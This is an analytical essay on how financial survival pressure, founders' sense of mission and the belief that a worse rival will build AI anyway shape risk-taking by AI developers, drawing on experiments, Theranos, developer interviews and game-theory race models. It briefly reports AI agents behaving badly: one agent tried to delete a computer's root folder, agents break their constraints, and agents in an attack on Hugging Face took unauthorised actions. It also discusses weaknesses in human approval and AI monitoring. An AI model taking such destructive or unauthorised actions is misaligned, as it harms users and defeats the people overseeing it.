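Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal a failed safety test is also breaking a rule for a cause, but regulators can examine the evidence and decide that the employee was wrong. A manager who hides the failed test prevents that review. Civil-rights leaders such as Martin Luther King argued that people who break a law on principle should do it openly and accept the penalty, which few corporate cover-ups would do.

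Klockars would punish even the officer who turned out to be right. Someone who believes that thousands of lives are at stake should be willing to pay a fine or lose a job to save them. The penalty discourages people who are less sure, or who care less about the cause than they claim. A company's penalty has to be large enough for the company to notice. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024), and the state utilities commission fined it $112,500 (*Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, Transport Topics). With the $500,000 criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million, or 0.02 per cent of what General Motors had invested. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. It took its whole fleet off the road and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

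## How pressure to keep a company alive changes risk-taking

Cruise could afford its fines, but its robotaxi business ended when General Motors stopped funding it. Most start-ups risk closing for lack of funding from the day they open. For a founder with a mission, closing could also mean that the cures or safer roads the company is working on never arrive. Such a founder might release an AI agent before anyone has tested it properly. But researchers disagree about whether the threat of failure makes people bolder or more cautious.

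### Competing predictions

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble would lose more on average (3,200 pounds), but 92 per cent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, such as what they have now, and take risks to avoid ending up below it. A founder about to lose a company might therefore accept a gamble they would refuse in a good year.

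Economists predict the same thing without assuming any psychological quirk. The owners of a nearly bankrupt company have little left to lose, so if they bet on a long shot, they keep most of the winnings and other people bear most of the losses. Economists call such bets gambling for resurrection. A standard example is the American savings and loan industry of the 1980s, in which some insolvent lenders made riskier loans with government-insured deposits.

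Threat-rigidity theory, which Barry Staw and colleagues proposed in 1981, predicts the opposite. People under threat take in less information, consider fewer options and fall back on what they know, so a frightened founder should avoid bold new projects. That isn't always safer for outsiders. If the company already plans to launch an agent on Friday, the rigid choice is to ignore a late warning and launch as planned.

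James March and Zur Shapira tried to reconcile these views with a model that Audia and Greve (2006) explain and extend in *Less Likely to Fail*. In the model, managers shift their attention between a target and the survival point, the level of performance at which the company fails. Managers thinking about the target see poor results as a gap that a bold move could close, while those thinking about survival see the same results as a step towards bankruptcy and avoid anything that might bring it closer. Audia and Greve suggest that managers concentrate on whichever point is nearer. Money, factories and staff let a company endure more bad years, so companies with more of these resources should respond to poor results by taking more risk, and companies with fewer should take less.

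### A company with three months of cash

Suppose a start-up makes an AI agent that manages other companies' computers. The start-up has enough cash for three months and must then repay a $10 million loan. It could launch a limited version of the agent, which its engineers have tested, and earn $9 million. Or it could launch the full version untested, with a 20 per cent chance of earning $30 million and an 80 per cent chance of earning nothing and destroying $20 million worth of customers' data.

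The owners have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. Customers could sue after a disaster, but the company would have no money to pay them. The table shows what each group would gain or lose, in millions of dollars.

| Group | Tested version | Full version succeeds (20%) | Full version fails (80%) | Full version, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
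| Owners | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Lenders | 9 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Customers who lose data | 0 | 0 | −20 | −16 |
| Everyone | 9 | 30 | −20 | −10 |

The owners do better with the untested version, although its expected overall result is a loss of $10 million, compared with a gain of $9 million for the tested version. They can estimate the probability of disaster, p, correctly and still choose the untested version because other people bear the loss, L. If the company had another $50 million in the bank, the owners would have to pay for the damage. They would then choose the tested version, because it would leave them with $49 million, compared with an average of $30 million for the untested one.

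A founder who cares about other people should count the customers' losses and choose the tested version, even though the company will close. But suppose the founder believes that the company's later products would do $100 million worth of good, and that nobody else would make them. The untested launch gives the company a 20 per cent chance of surviving to make them. That chance is worth $20 million, which raises the value of the untested launch from −$10 million to $10 million, slightly more than the $9 million from the tested version. An honest founder who believes in the mission therefore makes the same choice as a selfish owner, relying on a $100 million estimate that nobody can check.

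The theories predict different choices if the tested version earns $11 million instead, enough to repay the loan and leave the owners $1 million. The owners would still expect $4 million from the untested launch, so gambling for resurrection predicts that they would choose it. A manager who cared only about survival would choose the tested version, which is certain to keep the company open. A manager focused on reaching a target, such as $15 million in sales to impress investors, would choose the untested version because only that could reach it. In the original example, even a manager who cared only about survival had a reason to gamble, because the company was certain to close if it launched the tested version.

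### Evidence from shipyards and company accounts

Audia and Greve tested the model on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships swings widely and specialised machinery is hard to sell. The researchers compared each firm's profitability with its own recent record, then checked whether it expanded its factories. They had 178 firm-years of data, one for each year a firm supplied complete figures.

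When results fell below their usual level, small firms expanded less, while large firms either expanded more or did not react, depending on the measure. By one set of estimates, a fall in return on equity to ten percentage points below its usual level was associated with about 7 per cent less machinery at the smallest firm (538 employees) and about 31 per cent more at the largest, Mitsubishi (78,104 employees). The difference remained after Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow, so small firms were not expanding less simply because they lacked money to invest.

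The study covers few firms, and most of them were far from closing. Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies of how firms below their targets changed their risk-taking. Four suggested that these firms took more risk as results worsened, and two suggested that the firms took less.

Findings on financially distressed companies are also mixed. Assaf Eisdorfer reported in 2008 that distressed American firms invested more when conditions were volatile, while healthy ones invested less, as expected if the distressed firms were gambling with their lenders' money. But Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pension plans put more of their pension money into safe assets such as government debt. They should have bought more shares if gambling for resurrection were the general rule.

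If the shipbuilding pattern applies to AI, a rich frontier developer that has missed a target may take more risk than a small one that fears closing. That is a large extrapolation. A shipbuilder that expands too far mainly risks its own and its lenders' money, whereas a developer that launches an unsafe agent can harm people unconnected to the company.

### Experiments on survival and closure

In a laboratory experiment, *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, participants withdrew earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random. Withdrawing aggressively could increase their expected earnings but exposed them to bankruptcy. When survival and profit conflicted sharply, people kept too much cash in reserve and earned less. The design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the cause, and the pattern persisted when the feedback and task description were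 changed. These participants seem to have valued survival for its own sake, which made them more cautious. A founder with the same attachment to survival might gamble if caution could not save the company.

*When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?* (Yu, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 422 American adults, about half of them current or former business owners, each played 12 games as the owner of a declining business. Income changed every round and fell by $4 on average. Players could continue or pay $20 or $40 to close, and the best time to close was when they could no longer expect a profit in the next round. Some players won bonuses based on their results, averaging more than £28.

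Nobody closed at the best time in every game. Only 7.5 per cent always closed too early, and 10.4 per cent always closed too late or not at all. About 70 per cent closed too early in some games and too late in others. Business owners behaved much like everyone else. Yu also told one group that they had already put $9 million and 32 months into the business, which might have made them reluctant to close it. In that group, 9 per cent were always late, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

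Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky designed for single choices, does not explain why the same person made opposite mistakes. Yu suggests that people ignore probabilities, watch recent trends, and close when income falls below either of two personal limits, one for a satisfactory profit and one for the worst result they will tolerate. More than 87 per cent of closures followed at least one fall in income. However, the odds Yu set made falls about three times as common as rises, so many closures would have followed a fall even if people had chosen at random.

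The experiment gives little support to the idea that failure makes most people reckless. Yu wanted to isolate financial decisions, so the experiment left out much of what might keep a founder at a failing company, such as staff, reputation and a cause. Players who stayed too long lost only their own imaginary profits.

### Founders' ethics under strain

A founder in trouble can take a risk by launching an untested product, but can also lie about the tests. Palmer and Weiss (2021), in *The Unique Vulnerabilities of Entrepreneurial Ventures to Misconduct*, argue that founders are especially prone to "performance strain", which people feel when they badly want something and cannot get it honestly. Founders often see the company as part of themselves, and many have put their own and their friends' money into it. They are also trying to build something new, and others judge them by the growth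 they promise investors.

Strain can lead founders to cheat to reach a goal or to pretend they have reached it. Palmer and Weiss give the example of uBiome, which sold tests of gut microbes. When its technology fell short, the company reportedly used samples from babies and pets in place of adult samples. At the vegan mayonnaise company Just Mayo, employees reportedly bought the product from shops to inflate its sales figures.

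Investors can add to the pressure. A fund with shares in many start-ups can profit from one enormous success even if most of the others fail, so it may prefer a very risky plan to a sound one. Palmer and Weiss cite Jeremy Neuner, who ran a shared-office company that needed only $5 million a year in revenue to make money for everyone. He found that venture capitalists were not interested in a business that would only make a healthy profit.

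Palmer and Weiss chose their examples because something had gone wrong, so their examples don't show how many founders stay honest under the same strain. Other research is more favourable to founders. Branko Bucar and Robert Hisrich reported in 2001 that entrepreneurs held somewhat more ethical attitudes than managers. In 2015 Robert Baron and colleagues found that founders who wanted money were more prone to moral disengagement, the self-justification described in the previous section, while those who wanted self-fulfilment were less prone. If a mission motivates founders in the way a wish for self-fulfilment does, it might protect against some misconduct.

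The kind of passion may matter as well. Psychologists call passion obsessive when a person feels unable to leave an activity alone, and harmonious when it fits with the rest of their life. In 2013, Julien Bureau and colleagues linked obsessive passion to less moral conduct, apparently because it encouraged arrogance. They studied paintball players and other athletes, not founders. An obsessed founder could plausibly find it easier to excuse a lie when money is running out, but the combined effect of obsessive passion and financial pressure remains mostly theoretical.

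### Whether founders with a social mission break fewer rules

In *Do no harm?*, Carlson (2026) asked 1,109 people, some of them entrepreneurs, what they would do in two business situations. In one, they ran a start-up that used AI to analyse yoga and Pilates classes. An international chain would give them a contract for 110 studios if they guaranteed that the company had passed a security audit. The auditors had told them informally that the company would pass, but the certificate would not arrive for seven days and the chain wanted a signature within three. If they waited, a larger competitor might get the contract.

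Signing would have been fraudulent, though probably harmless if the auditors were right. In the other, less serious situation, the entrepreneur could sneak into a closed conference session to learn more about the costs and regulations affecting a new therapy. Those who chose to sneak in most often said their main reason was to learn how to use the therapy effectively and within the rules.

Entrepreneurs were markedly more likely than other people to break the rules, and especially to break them in both situations. Carlson counted entrepreneurs in health and wellness as prosocial because their work is meant to benefit patients as well as owners. They were not significantly less likely than other entrepreneurs to break the rules, even though people in that field were less inclined to think that rules depend on one's circumstances.

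Working in health care is weak evidence that a founder has a mission, since someone can open a clinic mainly for the money. The choices were also hypothetical, and neither company was about to close. Carlson's follow-up interviews with 28 entrepreneurs, nearly all in health and wellness, suggest that some break rules because they think following them would harm patients. Even so, the survey provides no evidence that a socially useful business makes its founder more careful about rules.

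### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos to help people who, like her, feared needles. The company promised to run more than a hundred reliable tests on a single drop of blood. Palmer and Weiss recount that its machine, the Edison, was not ready in time for a contract with the pharmacy chain Walgreens, so Theranos ran tests on commercial analysers instead. Investors were still putting in money as the company's value rose to $9 billion, according to the Academy of Management's *When Entrepreneurs Can't Acknowledge Failure, Disaster Strikes*. Theranos collapsed in 2018. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients.

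*A Fish Rots from the Head Down* (2026), a study by Janine Crivelli and three colleagues in the *Journal of Management*, examines how the fraud lasted so long among people who worked close to it. The researchers traced 15 years of the company's history through court testimony, internal emails, private messages, interviews and press reports. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, *A fish rots from the head down* (2026), founders can control both what employees know and how they interpret it. Founders can present a questionable act as necessary for the mission or the company's survival, and employees may have no independent information to challenge them with.

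Explanations for failure are easier to believe at a start-up. A failed blood test is plainly a problem at an established laboratory, but it might be a normal setback at a company inventing a new blood-testing machine. Staff at an AI company have similar trouble judging whether a failure is serious, because developers have not agreed which failed safety tests should stop a launch.

Crivelli and colleagues found that employees alternated between condoning and condemning the fraud. At first, many explained away irregularities, played down the possible harm or accepted workarounds they thought were temporary. Employees reassured one another that the mission required this. Their belief in the technology, and the years they had given to it, could make them doubt their own judgment instead of the company's.

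Employees' doubts grew as technical failures, misleading claims and harm to customers accumulated at Theranos. Intimidation kept some of them quiet for a time but destroyed their trust in the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Some eventually resigned, saved evidence or reported the company. Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather sat on the board, took his concerns to Holmes in 2014, quit after a scornful reply from her deputy, and later helped a reporter expose the company.

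It is hard to tell how much Holmes herself believed in the mission. Tourish and Willmott (2023), in *Despotic leadership and ideological manipulation at Theranos*, argue that the company's leaders used appealing ideals to make employees act as if they agreed. If so, Theranos is a poor example of a well-meaning founder. But the employees' sincerity helped the fraud continue, so a mission can weaken people's resistance even if their leader is cynical.

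Fear, pay and threats of legal action may also explain much of the silence. Researchers chose this company because of its fraud, and a single case chosen that way cannot show that a mission makes fraud more likely. Holmes also had fame and a fortune to lose, so survival pressure was not the only motive.

### Which AI risks developers act on

Developers can neglect risks without facing bankruptcy or deceiving anyone. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, a large, long-established company, who were building AI agents for customers or staff. Each came from a different product team and had already worked on reducing an agent's risks. In interviews of about an hour, they ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order. They then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and the safeguards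 against each.

Some of the risks were control risks. One developer said that an agent could break its rules, so "the constraints are not really constraints". The cybersecurity team noticed another developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files. The table shows the main reasons developers gave for acting on a risk or leaving it.

| Reason | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
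|---|---|
| **For acting** | |
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 |
| Users would lose trust or find it hard to use | 13 |
| It could fail seriously once in use | 12 |
| The company could break regulations | 11 |
| Clients or current business goals required it | 9 |
| **For leaving or postponing** | |
| A safeguard would add engineering work | 22 |
| The risk belonged to another team or seemed outside their role | 15 |
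| A safeguard would make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business goals came first | 10 |
| There was too little time | 9 |

Commercial goals sometimes supported safety. A bank's customers will not use an agent that gives wrong answers about credit cards, so the developer has a strong reason to correct them. Developers also gave some risks higher priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. They were most likely to put off risks that would harm people remote from the product, or whose remedy would take away something customers wanted. One developer postponed work on the risk of the agent exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

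Dividing work between teams could leave no one responsible for a risk. A developer who described himself as "the tech guy" said that regulatory concerns were "not really my concern". Another team depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that had built the tool did not consider the flaw a priority. In both examples, people could accept the risk because they believed it was someone else's job to address, whether or not they believed that the product would save lives.

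The safeguards were often unreliable or made the agent less useful. Seven developers mentioned having a person confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions, such as deleting a policy. Others limited the agent's tools or replaced its free choices with fixed steps. Each of these measures took away some of the independence that made the agent valuable. Seventeen developers worried that safeguards were inconsistent, often because another AI model did the checking and could also make mistakes.

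Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience with these risks, so other developers may be less aware of them. They counted how many people raised each reason, not how many risks those people left unfixed. The study covers one company and relies on what its developers chose to share, and the three researchers who coded the interviews worked there at the time. Lee and colleagues did not set out to measure whether developers had a mission, so they cannot show that having one made no difference, but they found that ordinary product work gives developers many other reasons to leave a risk alone.

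### Letting agents act without approval

Asking a person to approve each action works only if that person reads the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before taking actions such as changing a file, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed around 750 sessions did it in more than 40 per cent. In March it reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests.

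Habit and convenience could explain these figures even if the developers had no sense of mission. Suppose a developer receives 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request would arrive about once every ten days, after hundreds of harmless ones that the developer was right to approve. It would be easy to stop reading the requests, whatever the software was for.

People can let an agent work alone and still monitor it. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. The experienced users may have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. But an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

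The figures describe one company's customers, whose agents mostly do routine programming, not the people who train frontier models. Researchers could test the two explanations by watching the same developers work on a medical project and an ordinary one with similar deadlines and tools. If the developers skipped more approvals on the medical project, mission would be a plausible cause. If they skipped the same number on both, convenience would be the better explanation. In that case, companies would do more good by asking for fewer, more important approvals than by warning staff about misplaced idealism.

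## The belief that a worse rival would build it anyway

Some developers expect AI to be extremely dangerous but build it anyway because they think someone less careful would otherwise build it first. This "rival argument" can persuade someone who has estimated the danger honestly. Staff at Anthropic discussed it publicly in September 2026.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well and were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning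 that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that Anthropic's staff were racing because "they believe no one else will act responsibly" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

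Hubinger did not say in his reply why he stayed. Stanciuc plausibly infers that he finds the rival argument a good enough reason to keep working there. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, was more explicit, writing in a personal capacity that companies keep building both because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up money to say this, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

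Five days later Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about what a company that sees it should do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei wanted to slow down without stopping.

### Why a high estimate may not stop anyone

A 10 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 820 million lives. Developers who estimate the risk at 10 per cent and continue because they believe a worse rival would build the system anyway are accepting a higher risk than they otherwise would, rather than convincing themselves that the risk is low. They might refuse to create a 10 per cent chance of extinction that would not otherwise exist, but agree to work on the same system if they think the chance would be 15 per cent without them.

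The comparison is reasonable if its inputs are right. Let p₁ be the chance of disaster if the careful developer builds the system, p₂ the chance if the rival builds it, and q the chance that the rival really would build it. Taking the rival's place makes the world safer only if

p₁ < q × p₂

The table uses 10 per cent for p₁ and 15 per cent for p₂. Its last column treats the two risks as independent and shows what happens if the careful developer builds the system but fails to keep the rival out.

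| Chance the rival would build it (q) | Risk if the careful developer stops | Risk if it takes the rival's place | Risk if it builds and the rival may too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |
| 67% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 10% | 14% |

Building helps only in the top row, and only if it stops the rival from launching. That condition is hard to meet when several companies sell similar models at the same time. Amodei's best answer is that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If so, the last column overstates the danger, because the first system would reduce the risk from the second. But it could do so only if its developers had kept control of it.

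### Four premises

The usual version of the rival argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build the system whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
3. Our taking part does little to speed up the race.
4. Being at the frontier lets us influence how others build.

In November 2026, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. Critics reply that a race can look inevitable because every company cites the others as its reason to continue. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the race as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each thinks it would gain by defecting. Fear of antitrust law may also deter them from working together on safety, even where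 an agreement would be legal. To that extent, the race depends on rules that a government could change.

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, disputed the common view that everyone in AI wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If many developers are racing because they want to, one company's withdrawal would change little, which supports the first premise. But those developers also could not excuse themselves by saying they are trapped.

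The word "anyway" also doesn't specify when the rival would build the system. If the leading developer stopped and the next one needed a year to catch up, there would be another year for safety research. Stopping could therefore be worthwhile even if the first premise is true and the rival eventually builds the system.

It is hard to judge from inside a company whether it is more careful than its rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified taking part in AI development by presenting their own company as the better steward. They cannot all run the safest company, though two of them could be right that they are safer than the third. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on which rival the developer would displace. A careful company that mainly takes customers and researchers from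 the next most careful one does little to hold back the least careful.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes but argues that his concern comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would have delayed taking the company public if he were worried enough. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both could be right, since a company can make real sacrifices and still be unwilling to make the one that matters most. Hubinger's admission is also a reminder that being safer than a rival is not enough if neither has a plan.

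OpenAI's charter contains an unusual test of the second premise. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A developer that only wants the most careful team to win should be willing to do the same. If it can't imagine any rival deserving such help, it probably has some other reason for building AI.

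The third premise has become harder to defend as Anthropic has grown. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, adding a competitor to the industry, and by September 2026 Karpf described it as winning the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the objection that frontier companies, including Anthropic, do more harm than good by speeding up AI, but he joined Anthropic anyway, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. Defenders can argue that better chips and huge investment would have driven the race without Anthropic. Neither side can show by how many months the company has sped up or slowed AI development, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

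In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a developer might do the job more safely than its competitors. He isn't sure whether that makes it right to build, but he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility also has a greater one, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make building seem necessary. On this view, a developer can't justify building by citing the race if it does little to end it. Amodei has proposed laws and international coordination to slow the race, though Soares does not think Anthropic's conduct matches what its leaders say they believe.

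### The race to the top

Amodei relies most on the fourth premise, which he calls the "race to the top". He means that companies compete to be safe as well as to be first. When one developer publishes a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice, others copy it because they want the same customers, staff and press coverage.

For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. But the evidence is his recollection of his own company's influence, and a rival that becomes "more interested" may adopt only the parts that are easy and visible.

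Some public events fit his account. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their own within eight months. But METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry at the time, and governments were starting to ask for such documents, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer that wants more influence over safety therefore has a reason to build more capable models, and rivals respond to those models as well as to its safety practices. He adds that a company further back still has some influence. If that influence were nearly as strong, a mission-driven company could stay a step behind and avoid most of the acceleration. The case for leading therefore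 depends on how much influence a company gains by it, which Amodei does not estimate.

### When any one developer can launch

Even if every developer were careful and well-meaning, having several of them would be a problem. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for all. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

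In a hypothetical case, six developers each have an equally unsafe system and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and launching it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. The chance that at least one launches is therefore about 47 per cent, although each developer's own chance of error is only 10 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption. The companies hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and use similar safety tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The middle row of the table assumes a 20 per cent chance that they all rely on a misleading test. Each company has a 40 per cent chance of error if they do and a 2.5 per cent chance if they don't, so each company's overall chance of error is still 10 per cent.

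| How the mistakes are related | Chance that at least one launches | Chance that all six launch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47% | 1 in 1 million |
| Partly shared | 30% | About 1 in 1,200 |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Shared beliefs make an unsafe launch less likely, because there are fewer separate chances for someone to be wrong. They also make it more likely that when one developer is wrong, the others are too. If developers made mistakes independently, one about to launch an unsafe system would usually have five competitors who could warn it, but if they all made the same mistake, nobody would object.

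Developers share the belief that a worse rival would build a dangerous system anyway, and this makes them all more willing to launch. If six independent developers each became less strict because they expected the others to launch, and each one's chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system safe rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one unsafe launch would rise from 47 to 74 per cent. The unilateralist's curse is a reason for each developer to become stricter instead. To keep the combined chance at 10 per cent, each would have to lower its own to about 1.7 per cent. A developer that alone thinks a launch is safe should also ask why the other five disagree. If any one developer could veto a launch, however, the most pessimistic would decide for everyone, and a safe and useful system might never appear.

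By the same calculation, if a seventh developer joins with only a 2 per cent chance of error and the other six behave as before, the chance of an unsafe launch rises from 46.9 to 47.9 per cent, so even a very careful newcomer makes things slightly worse. If its example lowers the others' chance of error from 10 to 9.7 per cent each, that offsets the risk it adds. But if its entry makes them hurry and their chance of error rises to 10.3 per cent each, the added risk roughly doubles. The case for or against the newcomer depends on which effect is larger, and both are far too small for anyone to measure.

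### Racing towards a shared disaster

In a 2013 game-theory model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams racing to build powerful AI can trade safety for speed. More teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety to overtake its rivals.

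Tan, whose paper first appeared in 2025, asks whether a big enough disaster would scare developers out of racing. In Tan's preemption model, two developers decide whether to launch before the other does. V is the value of the AI if it works safely, π is the chance that it does, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each developer, I is the cost of building, and S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

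First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A disaster that ruins everyone also ruins the developer that waited, so the catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out when a developer compares coming first with coming second. The developer therefore launches once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Launching is worth the risk in its own right only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two limits the "suicide region", where each developer expects to lose by launching but still prefers it to being beaten. The table gives both limits for an illustrative case with an 80 per cent chance of safety, a building cost of 10 and nothing for second place.

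| Limit | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer launches to beat its rival | V above 12.5 | V above 12.5 |
| Launch is worth the risk | V above 62.5 | V above 112.5 |

If V is 40 and the loss from a catastrophe is 200, a developer expects to lose 18 by launching and 40 by waiting while its rival launches. Both would lose nothing if neither launched, but neither can bring that about alone.

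In this version of the model, doubling the harm from a catastrophe does not make a launch more likely. It widens the range in which developers launch even though it is a bad bet. The model also assumes the first premise of the rival argument, since a developer compares leading only with following, so it cannot show that a race is inevitable. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, in which developers choose whether to race. There, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the real race has already begun. They disagree mainly about whether developers still have a credible way to stop together.

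Another doubtful assumption is that the second developer gets almost nothing. If it got a quarter of the prize, V would have to reach 25, twice the earlier figure, before anyone launched to beat a rival. With an equal split, there would be no reason to rush. Anthropic started years after OpenAI and has caught up with it, so coming second has not ruled out success so far. Tan expects human-level AI to be different because it would give its owner a lead in everything else, including weapons and research. A developer who doubts that it would give such a lead has much less reason to race.

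Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize stays the same. The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of this prediction. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, about six weeks after Hugging Face stopped the agents, and evidently neither company left the race.

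### The saviour's trap

Developers in the basic model are equally safe and know it. Tan then lets each believe that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. With nothing for second place, the advantage of launching first becomes

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

where π₁ is the developer's own chance of success, as it sees it, and π₂ is its rival's. The last term is the "saviour premium", the disaster it believes it would prevent by keeping the rival from going first. Take 80 per cent for itself, 70 per cent for the rival and 200 for the catastrophe. The premium is 20, more than the building cost of 10, so the developer would launch even if the AI had no commercial value at all. And because D multiplies the premium, the developers who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest motive to race.

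A developer is right to go first if it really is safer than its rival and the rival really is about to launch. Everyone then faces a 20 per cent chance of disaster instead of 30. But if the developer is wrong about being safer, going first does not reduce the risk, and two rivals that each claim to be safer than the other cannot both be right.

A careful developer can also lose its safety advantage by rushing. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on research and λ is how fast the developer learns. After two years, a careful developer with a λ of 0.8 a year reaches 80 per cent, and a rival with a λ of 0.6 reaches 70 per cent. If the careful developer launches after one year to be sure of winning, its system has only a 55 per cent chance of being safe. Letting the less careful rival take the full two years would have been safer.

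Tan gives Amodei as an example of this reasoning. Amodei rejects the description, writing that he wants to influence other companies, not to shut them out or rush to finish a safe system before a rival finishes an unsafe one. But he does argue for staying ahead of authoritarian states, and the saviour premium fairly describes that part of his position. In September he wrote that not building AI could simply give it to those states.

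### Rotblat and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, shows what can happen when the rival that justified the work drops out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, feared in 1939 that Germany would build a bomb. He thought only the ability to retaliate could stop Hitler from using it, and he joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience.

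In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat faded, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how their work was used.

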